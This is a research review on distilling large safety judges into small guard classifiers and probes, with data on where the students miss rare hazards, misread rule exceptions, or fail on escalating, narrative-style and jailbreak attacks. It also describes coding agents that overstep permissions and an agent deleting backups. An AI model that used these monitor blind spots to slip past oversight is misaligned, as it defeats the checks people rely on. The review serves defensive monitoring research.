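The most direct evidence from safety classification comes from *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which compared the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix test set. The small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. *SafeRoute* also scored a hypothetical "oracle" with access to the gold labels, which uses the large guard's verdict only when the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right. The oracle needed the large guard on only 5.09% of inputs and had an F1 of 0.810.

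One such input is a question about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The response suggests dragging it to a closet, a dumpster or a body of water, where other characters won't notice it. The gold label is "safe", and the large guard also labels the exchange safe, but the small guard labels it harmful. Most of the wording would fit a request for help concealing a murder, and only a few details show that it concerns a game. This error is a false alarm, so hard inputs can cause unjustified penalties as well as missed hazards.

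Consulting the large model on one input in twenty gives a much higher score than consulting it on all of them, because the small guard is right on some inputs where the large one is wrong, and the oracle keeps those verdicts. Lee and colleagues don't report how many such inputs there are, but the three F1 scores and the 5.09% together imply that they make up between about 2% and 7% of the test set. The following counts, per 1,000 inputs, are one possibility that fits all four figures.

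| | Large guard right | Large guard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard right | 840 | 41 |
| Small guard wrong | 51 | 68 |

Here the small guard makes 119 errors and the large guard 109, while the oracle makes only the 68 errors that both guards make. F1 is $2T/(2T+E)$, where $T$ is the number of harmful inputs caught and $E$ is the number of errors. If the small guard catches 121 harmful inputs, the large guard 130 and the oracle 145, their F1 scores are 0.670, 0.705 and 0.810.

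If the small guard made all of the large guard's errors and some more of its own, the upper right cell would be zero and the oracle would score the same as the large guard. Sending every disputed input to the large guard would give an F1 of 0.705, because the final verdicts would all match the large guard's. The oracle reaches 0.810 only because it uses gold labels to decide when to ignore the large guard. The accuracy lost by using the small guard is therefore the gap between 0.670 and 0.705, while the oracle's higher score reflects how much the two guards' errors differ. The same figures imply that the large guard would have avoided only about a third to a half of the small guard's errors.

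It is also unclear whether the small guard was distilled from the large one. Lee and colleagues treat it as a distilled model, but Fedorov and colleagues describe the standard 1-billion-parameter version as a pretrained language model fine-tuned on safety data. They report distillation only for the compressed version, and name its teacher as Llama Guard 2 in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another. The 5.09% may therefore come from comparing two guards from the same family that were trained separately. A guard distilled from the judge would learn some of the judge's mistakes, so the two would probably share more errors, and the oracle's lead over the judge would be smaller.

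On HarmBench, the oracle used the large guard most often for an attack that uses persuasive arguments to obtain a harmful response, and less often for a well-known attack that appends a machine-generated string to the request. Lee and colleagues suggest that the small guard's training data contained many examples of the second attack. That fits the view that distillation preserves accuracy best on familiar cases, although persuasive arguments could also be harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to rarity.

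Scores for broad categories can hide losses on rare hazards. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged some hazards because there were too few public examples for separate categories. For example, weapons and violent crime are both in the physical harm category, so a student could do much worse on weapons with little effect on that category's F1.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

The concern predates safety judges, and the most detailed measurements come from image classification. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained one student on the original labels and another of the same design with the help of a teacher's predictions, then compared the two class by class. This measures what a student gains or loses by learning from a teacher as well as from the original labels, not the gap between student and teacher.

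The experiments used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, and a modified version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Data | Teacher and student | Average accuracy | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34 layers, 34 layers | +0.42 | −2.60 |
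| ImageNet | 50 layers, 34 layers | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ImageNet | 34 layers, 18 layers | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56 layers, 56 layers | +1.93 | +2.53 |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes | 56 layers, 56 layers | +2.17 | −1.46 |

In the first row, the student is as large as its teacher, so lack of capacity can't explain the loss. The two CIFAR-100 rows suggest that scarcity matters, because distillation helped the worst classes when examples were plentiful and hurt them when examples were scarce. However, the scarce-data loss was small in absolute terms. Accuracy in the ten worst classes fell by more than half, but only from 2.33% without a teacher to 0.87% with distillation, a drop of 1.46 percentage points.

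A class can be rare without losing accuracy in distillation. On a similarly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.40 points. Some classes are evidently easy enough to learn from a few examples.

To find out where the losses came from, Lukasik and colleagues divided the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. For each group, they computed the teacher's average margin, which is its probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other. The margin was negative in five groups, so on average the teacher favoured a wrong answer there. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in those groups.

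Results from a test with 1,000 classes are relevant to a safety verdict with only two values, because many kinds of harm share the label "unsafe". A student can lose accuracy on one kind of harm while doing well on the label as a whole. Lukasik and colleagues found this pattern in a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. Distillation raised the model's overall accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered its accuracy by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

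Hooker and colleagues studied compression, which shrinks a network without training a separate student on its outputs. They either removed weights or stored them with fewer bits, and trained 30 networks for each setting. They defined a flip as an image where the compressed networks' most common prediction differed from the uncompressed networks' most common prediction. The results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images included the following:

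| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy by about four points, but it changed the relative accuracy of almost two-thirds of the classes. Some classes improved, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

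The results for light compression are less persuasive. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if a difference that large had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test even if compression had no effect. With 16-bit storage, 58 classes passed, which is barely more. This setting left accuracy almost unchanged but still produced 2,019 flips, so many of the flips under light compression probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

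Many of the flipped images were also hard for the uncompressed networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine a sample, the label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the flipped images and 9% of the others. The flipped images also more often showed several objects that could each have been the label. Some of the apparent loss was therefore disagreement about images with no clear answer. Likewise, if a small safety classifier departs from the large judge's verdict on a borderline step, that is weaker evidence of lost accuracy than if it misses the deletion of a backup.

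### Training for the worst class

If averaging causes the neglect of rare cases, a developer can change what the student averages. Lukasik and colleagues kept the average but varied the weight of the teacher's predictions by class. For class $y$, they set it to

$$w_y=\max\!\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_y-\bar p_{\text{other}}\,]\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class, $\bar p_{\text{other}}$ is its average probability for the other classes, and the expectation runs over held-out examples of class $y$. The original labels get the remaining weight, $1-w_y$. A developer could apply the same rule to kinds of violation. If the judge gives known examples of one kind an average probability of 80% of being unsafe, its weight is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. If it gives them only 30%, its weight is zero and the student learns from gold labels alone.

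This method raised accuracy on the ten worst classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 from 0.87% to 4.20%, and average accuracy rose too. On ImageNet, it recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the ten worst classes had lost in distillation. But the method depends on gold labels, and a developer who uses a judge to avoid hand-labelling may have few of them.

*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst class, $\max_y L_y$. The method measures the student's loss on each class in a held-out set, raises the weights of the classes with the highest losses, trains the student for a few steps with the new weights, and repeats. The class weights in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' recipe serve a similar purpose but stay fixed throughout training.

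Wang and colleagues tried this objective for the teacher, the student or both. The table compares ordinary distillation with the combination that did best on the worst class. The teacher and student are the same size. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data | Ordinary: worst class | Ordinary: average | Best combination: worst class | Best combination: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
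| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8% | 74.6% | 45.3% | 73.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 4.2% | 59.7% | 17.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | 36.7% | 69.5% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes | 0.0% | 43.9% | 13.2% | 31.9% |

These gains are slightly overstated, because the best combination was chosen by its score on the test data. In four of the five cases, average accuracy also fell. On CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 3.3 points while average accuracy fell by 1.8. If a file agent's student changed by the same amounts, and all the lost accuracy was false alarms, it would wrongly penalize about 180 more steps in 10,000. If ten of those 10,000 steps were hazardous, it would catch about 0.33 more of them on average. On TinyImageNet, average accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

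The exception is CIFAR-10 with rare classes, where both figures rose because ordinary distillation did so badly. A network trained on the labels alone got 57.3% on the worst class, compared with 36.7% for the distilled student. This looks inconsistent with the improvement Lukasik and colleagues found on a similar dataset. The difference may be because their training loss can include the original labels, while Wang and colleagues' students learned only from the teacher's predictions. A safety student trained only on a judge's verdicts would also learn without the original labels.

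The teacher with the best worst-class accuracy did not always produce the best student. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary teacher scored 86.5% on its worst class, and a student trained from it for the worst class reached 90.9%. A teacher trained for the worst class scored 90.1%, but the corresponding student reached only 85.1%. Wang and colleagues' analysis points to how well the teacher's probabilities track the true ones within each class, which they measure by

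$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{p_y(x)}{\bar p_y}-\frac{\eta_y(x)}{\pi_y}\right| .$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the teacher's probability for class $y$ on input $x$, $\eta_y(x)$ is the true probability, and $\bar p_y$ and $\pi_y$ are their averages over all inputs. Suppose a judge gives a rare hazard 2% where the true probability is 4%, and 20% where it is 40%. Its probabilities are half what they should be, but they contribute no error for that hazard because dividing by the averages removes the difference. If the judge instead gives hard labels and always answers "safe", the student's training has nothing to scale up.

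These methods also require each example to be labeled by type of hazard. A developer can raise the weight on backup changes only after recognizing them as a kind of violation and collecting held-out examples. A hazard with no examples gets no extra weight, and a handful of examples gives a very noisy estimate of the loss.

### Sending hard inputs back to the judge

A developer can instead accept the student's mistakes and call the judge on inputs where they are likely. Lee and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to recognize inputs that the small guard gets wrong and the large one gets right. The router reads the internal state that the small guard already computes at the end of the input. Inputs that only the large guard gets right are scarce, so the researchers added seven paraphrases of every training example.

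The researchers compared the router with a simpler rule that uses the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain (a score between about 11% and 89%). Averaged over six test sets, the router's F1 at finding the hard inputs was 0.496, compared with 0.347 for the uncertainty rule. The gap was wider on WildGuardMix (0.543 to 0.295). The uncertainty rule scored higher on OpenAI Moderation (0.417 to 0.350), and did so again when the researchers used a different large guard.

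An F1 near 0.5 is useful but modest. If the router's precision and recall were equal, it would find about half of the hard inputs, and about half of its calls to the large guard would be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues report that the combined system is about as accurate as the large guard and adds less delay than the other rules they tested, but it remains well short of the oracle.

The uncertainty rule is weaker because the small guard's uncertainty doesn't show whether the large guard would do better. Both may be uncertain, in which case calling the large guard helps little. Also giving the router the large guard's internal state improved the router's accuracy, but the large guard then had to process every input, which made the system slower than using the large guard alone.

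Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on what routing errors can cost:

$$R_{\text{router}}\le R_{\text{oracle}}+M\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

$R$ is the average loss of each system, $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the router assigns wrongly, and $M$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. If the router is wrong on 4% of inputs, the bound allows an extra loss of $0.2M$, because those inputs may be the ones on which the guards differ most. The router must also be trained on gold labels and enough examples of hard inputs, so it could miss a rare hazard for the same reason that the student does.

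*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a low-compute classifier that reads the internal activations of the model receiving the request, decided the clear cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases where the probe's score fell between two thresholds. The probe learned from labelled datasets, so it is not a distilled copy of Flash, but the comparison still shows where a classifier that uses much less compute is less accurate.

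| Kind of attack | In the probe's training data | Missed by probe | Missed by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests placed among very long code | no | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | no | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe matches Flash on short attacks but misses about twice as many of the escalating conversations and narratives. This supports the view that the loss falls on hard inputs. But the probe does better than Flash on jailbreaks and long prompts, although its training data contained neither, so a lack of training examples doesn't always make the probe less accurate than Flash.

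The two classifiers fail on different inputs, so a cascade can outperform both. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts than the optimum raised the error again, because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's on prompts where the probe was more reliable.

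The cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain because the error bars overlap. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a cascade could score better without catching more attacks.

The savings could still make it practical to use a judge during training. At the speed of the reasoning guard that Liu and colleagues timed, judging 8% of a million steps would take about 18 hours, compared with nine days for all of them. But a cascade with score thresholds sends the judge only the steps to which the student gives an intermediate score. If the student has never learned that shortening the retention period destroys backups, it may give that step a 1% chance of being a violation, and the step won't be sent to the judge.

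## The case that what is lost is the reading of rules, context and exceptions

Some researchers think the student does a different job from the judge. Reweighting the loss and calling the judge on hard inputs both assume that it does the same job less accurately. A judge reads a rule and works out whether it covers the situation at hand. A student usually has the rule fixed in its weights and can only sort actions into types that the judge tended to call safe or unsafe. If these researchers are right, the file agent's student has learned that deletions outside the workspace are bad, and it will penalize them even when the user has asked for them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) similarly say that fast guard models depend too much on the kind of content and the order of the rules, and too little on what the rules say.

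Distillation often gives the student less input, removes written reasoning and leaves far fewer parameters, and any of these changes could cause this loss. The remedy depends on the cause. A bigger network can't help if the student isn't given the user's request, but if it is given the request and misinterprets it, better training examples may be enough.

### What missing input costs

The cost of withheld input can be worked out exactly. Let $x$ be what the student sees, such as the proposed command, and $z$ what only the judge sees, such as the user's messages. The judge gives the action a probability $p(x,z)$ of being unsafe. The same command can occur in many situations, and $\bar p(x)$ is the judge's average probability over all of them. The student has to give one probability, $q(x)$, for every one of those situations, so its average divergence from the judge on that command is

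$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\mid x\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\mid x\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right measures how much the judge's verdict varies with the hidden information. It doesn't depend on the student, so adding parameters or data can't reduce it. The second term is zero when $q=\bar p$, so the best possible student returns the judge's average verdict for the command.

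If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, $\bar p(x)$ is the share of cases that it calls unsafe. A student that gives one verdict per command must disagree with the judge on at least the smaller of the two shares, so its overall rate of flips $f$ satisfies

$$f\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\big(\bar p(x),\,1-\bar p(x)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the file agent proposes 1,000 deletions outside the workspace, the user authorised 100 of them, and the judge classifies them all correctly. If the student receives only the command, and the command doesn't indicate whether the deletion was authorised, its best score is 0.9 for all 1,000. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all and is wrong about the 100 authorised ones. A threshold above 0.9 would clear those 100, but it would also clear the 900 forbidden ones. If the developer uses raw scores as penalties, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for each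 deletion, whether or not it had permission.

In practice, the command often gives a clue about whether the user authorised the deletion. Suppose 120 of the deletions target log folders and the user authorised 90 of those, but only 10 of the other 880. The best student now passes the log deletions and flags the rest. This reduces its errors from 100 to 40, but the 100 were all false alarms, while 30 of the 40 are forbidden deletions that it lets through.

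The floor limits how closely the classifier can agree with the judge, but a classifier can do better without information that the judge misreads. Anthropic's judge, for example, missed fewer dangerous actions when it didn't see the user's messages.

Leaving out the text of a fixed rule doesn't raise the floor, because the text is the same in every case and so can't explain why the judge's verdicts vary. Leaving it out does matter when one student has to apply several rules.

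### Whether guard models use the rules in their input

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) comes close to testing how much a guard gains from having a rule's text in its input. WildGuard's prompt has no place for a custom policy. The researchers trained another guard on the same dataset, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and apparently included the policy in its input. Both guards have an average F1 of 0.832 on standard safety tests. On custom policies that neither had trained on, WildGuard scores 0.688 and the other guard 0.845. The two started from different language models, which may explain part of the gap, but their equal scores on the standard tests suggest that the missing policy text explains most of it.

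A guard's verdict can also depend little on the rules it is given. Li and colleagues tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the list, which changes the right verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model with 4 billion parameters, changed its verdict accordingly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to read custom policies, did so in only 36%. In the other cases, it presumably reacted to something in the conversation that usually accompanies a violation.

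The 64% is hard to interpret because Qwen3-4B has an F1 of only 26.9% even with the full list of rules. This suggests that it already labels many violations as safe, and such a model could do well on this test without reading the input closely. The other two figures make a better comparison, because the reasoning version of Qwen and DynaGuard have nearly the same F1 with the full list (55.1% and 56.6%) but differ greatly once the broken rule is removed.

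The order of the rules should not affect a verdict. When Li and colleagues shuffled the list on another benchmark, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen with reasoning stayed at about 77%. They conclude that specialised training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one guard and does not compare a judge with its own student. DynaGuard is a separate model with twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and its own training data.

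### What written reasoning adds

To measure the effect of reasoning, Sreedhar and colleagues trained several guard models from the same starting model on the same dataset. They trained one version to give only the labels and another to write reasoning as well, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had supplied for each example. They trained a further version to work with or without reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt.

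The custom policies came from two benchmarks. One covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a system's instructions. The other describes settings where ordinary safety assumptions don't hold, such as a game that permits slurs or legal work that requires graphic descriptions of violence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | Standard tests | Advice bans and similar policies | Unusual settings | Custom average |
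|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Llama, 8 billion, with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Llama, trained both ways, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Llama, trained both ways, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Gemma, 4 billion, labels only | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| Gemma, 4 billion, with reasoning | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.834 |

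Reasoning raises the larger guard's average score on custom policies by 0.033, and nearly all of that gain comes from the unusual settings. The view predicts a gain in those settings because the guard has to set aside what it learned about harmful content and apply a different policy.

The guard trained both ways gives the cleanest measurement of what reasoning adds, because the same weights produce verdicts with and without it. Turning reasoning on raises its score by 0.033 in the unusual settings and lowers it by 0.007 on the other policies. With reasoning off, it still scores 0.010 higher than the guard trained on labels alone. Training it to write reasoning seems to have slightly improved its direct verdicts, which would let a student keep part of the benefit without the delay. These differences are small, and scores in the unusual settings can vary by about 0.02 between repeated runs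 of the same guard.

Reasoning adds almost nothing to the smaller Gemma guard's average F1, but the effect varies widely by category. F1 rises from 0.826 to 0.916 on attempts to override instructions and falls from 0.874 to 0.745 on the ban on tax advice. Evidently, reasoning doesn't reliably prevent a model from misreading a rule, and it may lead a small model to the wrong answer.

*ADAGUARD* helps explain why average gains are so modest. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) classed each pair of input and policy as easy or hard by how often three other models agreed on the verdict. For a guard based on Gemma 4, F1 on the easy pairs stayed between about 85% and 90% with or without reasoning. On the hard pairs, reasoning added seven to nine points before the final stage of training. For a second guard, based on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, reasoning raised F1 on the hard pairs from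 21.8% to 44.9%. If most of a benchmark is easy, its average score will show little of this gain. Easy test data could partly explain the earlier finding in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that reasoning made no measurable difference.

Reasoning also overturns correct verdicts. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared the verdict each guard reached by reasoning with one it gave directly on the same input. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the Gemma-based guard chose to reason, and overturned a correct one in about 17%. For the Nemotron-based guard, the figures were 20% and 18%.

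More reasoning can make a guard worse. On Kazemi Rad and colleagues' custom policies, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7% at its lowest reasoning effort and 77.7% at its highest, where it wrote about eight times as much.

### Rules with exceptions

*SafePyramid*, a benchmark by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of whether models can apply rules that modify one another. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each comes with three versions of a policy, and the model being tested has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

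At the first level, each rule applies on its own. The second level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can impose a stricter one. In one conversation, the chatbot explains how to use a named person's social media posts without saying that this isn't legal advice, which would normally break a basic rule. But the user is under pressure from an editor to meet a deadline, and in that situation an exception replaces the basic rule with a requirement to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot doesn't do this either, so it has broken the exception's requirement and not the basic rule. A model that only detects the missing disclaimer gives the wrong answer.

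The third level keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in terms of an invented framework, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

Each score below is an average across four versions of the test. The strictest version requires an exact match with the correct list of violations, and the most lenient typically allows one missing rule and one extra. For the lower rows, Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and included the other rules that affect it.

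| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 55.7% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| *One rule at a time* | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% |
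| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 58.3% | 53.4% | 21.9% |
| FlexGuard, 8 billion | 46.9% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

The specialised guards' failures in the upper rows seem to come from exceptions, but policy length may also contribute. The average policy grows from 16 rules to 29 between the first two levels, and a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. For GPT-5.5, the published disagreement rates imply errors on roughly 4% of the rules at both levels, so the extra length could explain its whole decline. The larger safeguard model does get worse per rule, with its implied error rate rising from about 7% to at least 11%.

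When that model handles one rule at a time, its score with exceptions rises from 12.1% to 64.7%, almost the same as its score on separate rules. It can apply an exception reasonably well once someone has found the relevant one. The file agent has one rule with one exception, which is closer to this easier task than to a policy of 29 rules.

Comparing the two safeguard models is also the closest test here of whether too few parameters cause the loss. Measured one rule at a time, the larger model leads by 7.0 points on separate rules, 11.3 on rules with exceptions and 5.3 in the invented framework. A smaller model may therefore lose somewhat more on exceptions than elsewhere. FlexGuard is smaller still and loses far more, but it comes from a different developer and was trained differently. *SafePyramid* does not compare a judge with a student trained on its verdicts.

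Exceptions cause trouble for frontier models too. On separate rules, most errors occur where the conversation makes clear whether the rule applies, often because the model matches a keyword and ignores who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. When the policy has exceptions, they are the largest source of errors for most models, though they make up only about a fifth of the rules. A common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, even though the rest of the conversation rules it out.

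A judge that applies exceptions too readily will label some violations as safe, much as Anthropic's judge wrongly treated a user's remark as consent, and a student that copies it closely will do the same. The judge's labels are probably least trustworthy on the cases where the student is most likely to depart from them, which makes it harder to count those departures as lost accuracy. The answer key in *SafePyramid* has a similar weakness, since three frontier models decided its labels by majority vote, though experts who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with over 90% of them.

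More reasoning helps with rules that interact. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest made little difference on separate rules, but added 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points in the invented framework. Model size and training can't explain these gains, because both settings use the same model.

### Teaching the student to read the rule

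One option for developers who want to keep a small student is to give it the missing input. If the file agent's student sees the user's messages, the error floor disappears, and the student can learn to recognise "a deletion the user asked for" as one more type of action. The judge and student then differ in how well they handle unfamiliar wording and unusual requests, rather than in kind.

If every training example includes the same rule text, the student can ignore it and do just as well, so it won't learn how to respond when the rule changes. To prevent this, Li and colleagues gave almost every one of their 40,000 training examples a different list of rules in a different order. They then tested guards on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom policies, after shuffling its rules and deleting the violated rule from some examples. A version of their 4-billion-parameter guard that used no reasoning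 got 68.1% of verdicts right, compared with 59.5% for the DynaGuard model of the same size. The two guards differ in other ways, but the varied lists probably explain much of the gap.

Sreedhar and colleagues also found that training on more varied rules helped. When they added conversations in which a chatbot had to stay within a list of permitted topics, a reasoning guard's average F1 on custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893. A developer could apply the same idea to exceptions by training the file agent's student on two versions of each deletion, one with a prior request from the user and one without, each labelled with the judge's verdict.

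Another reply is to distil the judge's reasoning along with its verdicts, so that the student learns to write its own. This gives up some of the speed that justified using a student. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full reasoning made a guard take 2.7 times as long per input, and cutting the reasoning to one sentence reduced that to 1.35 times. The short version did as well as the full one on standard tests, but on custom policies it scored 0.854, only about a quarter of the gain from full reasoning.

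Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested a Gemma-based guard that reasoned only about policies it classified as difficult. It scored 88.2% on custom policies, the same as when it reasoned about every policy, compared with 86.6% with no reasoning. The average time per input was 11.6 seconds with reasoning about every policy, 7.5 seconds with selective reasoning, and 2.6 seconds with none.

A student that writes good reasoning may still not act on it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a serious risk in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and others that describe a harmless request and answer "unsafe". To reduce these mismatches, the researchers score each piece of reasoning in the training data on whether it applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it, and discard those that score badly. Training on the rest reduced both kinds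 of mismatch, and a further stage that adjusts the internal activations linking reasoning to verdict reduced them again. The gain in accuracy was small. Their 7-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 81.6% on five sets of prompts, compared with 80.8% for an earlier reasoning guard of about the same size. Those prompts test for general harm more than for exceptions to a rule.

None of this work shows how much of a judge's accuracy a student keeps when it learns the judge's reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, *LPG* and *ConsisGuard*, the large model was given the correct verdict before it wrote its explanation, so the students learned from gold labels and explanations for them. A judge that had to reach its own verdict would sometimes argue persuasively for the wrong one, and its student would learn from that too.

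The remaining reply is to keep the reasoning without writing it out. Li and colleagues' full guard replaces its written analysis with ten internal states, four for the user's intent and six for the rules that might apply. The network computes each state from the one before and feeds it back in as if it were the next word. It then writes only the verdict and the numbers of any broken rules. During training, the guard learns to match the internal state that written reasoning would have produced just before the verdict. It must also be able to reconstruct a short summary of the reasoning from the ten states, which makes them less likely to hold information unrelated to the policy.

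On the altered version of DynaBench, the guard got 72.2% of verdicts right with ten internal states, about 73.1% with written reasoning and 68.1% with neither. The internal states therefore recover about four-fifths of the accuracy that written reasoning adds, in roughly a fifth of the time. They still take 871 milliseconds per input, slightly longer than the slow reasoning guard that Liu and colleagues timed. Liu and colleagues' own guard uses a similar method and was far faster, so the delay must depend heavily on hardware, software and input length.

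## How agreement is measured and what an average hides

A student that agrees with its judge on 99.9% of steps could still fit any of the three views. It might be almost as good as the judge, miss most rare hazards, or penalise most permitted exceptions, since hazards and exceptions can each make up less than 0.1% of the steps. Which view a test supports depends on what it measures and how many steps with hazards or exceptions it contains.

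### One log, several measures

Suppose a developer runs the judge and the student on 1,000,000 steps from the file agent. The judge flags 1,000 of them. The student flags 400 of those and 500 others.

| | Student: unsafe | Student: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Judge: safe | 500 | 998,500 | 999,000 |
| Total | 900 | 999,100 | 1,000,000 |

Agreement is the share of steps on which the judge's and the student's verdicts match, here 998,900 out of 1,000,000, or 99.89%. The other 1,100 steps are flips. A classifier that labels every step "safe" would detect no unsafe steps, yet it would agree with the judge on 99.90% of steps, slightly more than the student does.

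The results are very different when measured by recall on the judge's positives. The student catches 400 of 1,000, or 40%, while the classifier that always answers "safe" catches none.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. It asks how often the two models would agree if each flagged as many steps as it does now but picked them at random. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

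$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=0.001\times0.0009+0.999\times0.9991\approx0.9981 .$$

This gives a kappa of about 0.42 for the student and exactly 0 for the classifier that always answers "safe". When flags are this rare, kappa almost equals the F1 score measured against the judge's verdicts, which is also 0.42 here.

The last measure is the average divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Stanton and colleagues report it alongside agreement because it also reflects changes in a score that leave the verdict the same. But it is still an average over all steps. Suppose the judge gave each of the 600 missed steps a 95% chance of being a violation and the student gave each 5%. The divergence on each step would be about 2.65, but together the 600 steps would add only 0.0016 to the average over the log. If the student gave 3% to the ordinary steps where the judge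 gave 1%, that would add about 0.009, nearly six times as much, without changing a verdict. A developer who chose the student with the lowest average divergence might therefore get one that matched the judge more closely on ordinary steps but still missed the hazards.

Overall recall can also hide losses on rare hazards. Suppose 50 of the judge's 1,000 flags concern irreversible actions, such as shortening a backup's retention period, and the student catches 5 of them. Its recall is 10% on these and about 42% on the other 950. Catching the remaining 45 would raise agreement by less than 0.005 percentage points. Testing whether the loss falls on rare hazards therefore requires a separate count for irreversible actions. Separate counts of this kind revealed the subgroup losses in image classifiers.

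If students lose the exceptions to a rule, their errors should mostly be false alarms on steps that the judge passed, so testing this view requires the false-positive rate on those exceptions. Suppose the log contains 500 user-requested deletions outside the workspace, and 400 of the student's 500 extra flags fall on them. The false-positive rate is 80% on these deletions and 0.05% on all the steps that the judge called safe. Recall would be the same if the student had handled every exception correctly.

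### Whether to correct for chance

Kappa can fall to zero on rare violations even when two raters almost always agree. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compares several judges with human annotators. For a judge based on Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.85 on the file-reading measure, but −0.01 on changes to the system environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values mainly to how rarely agents committed those two violations. Chance agreement was therefore close to 1, and a few disagreements were enough to push kappa below zero.

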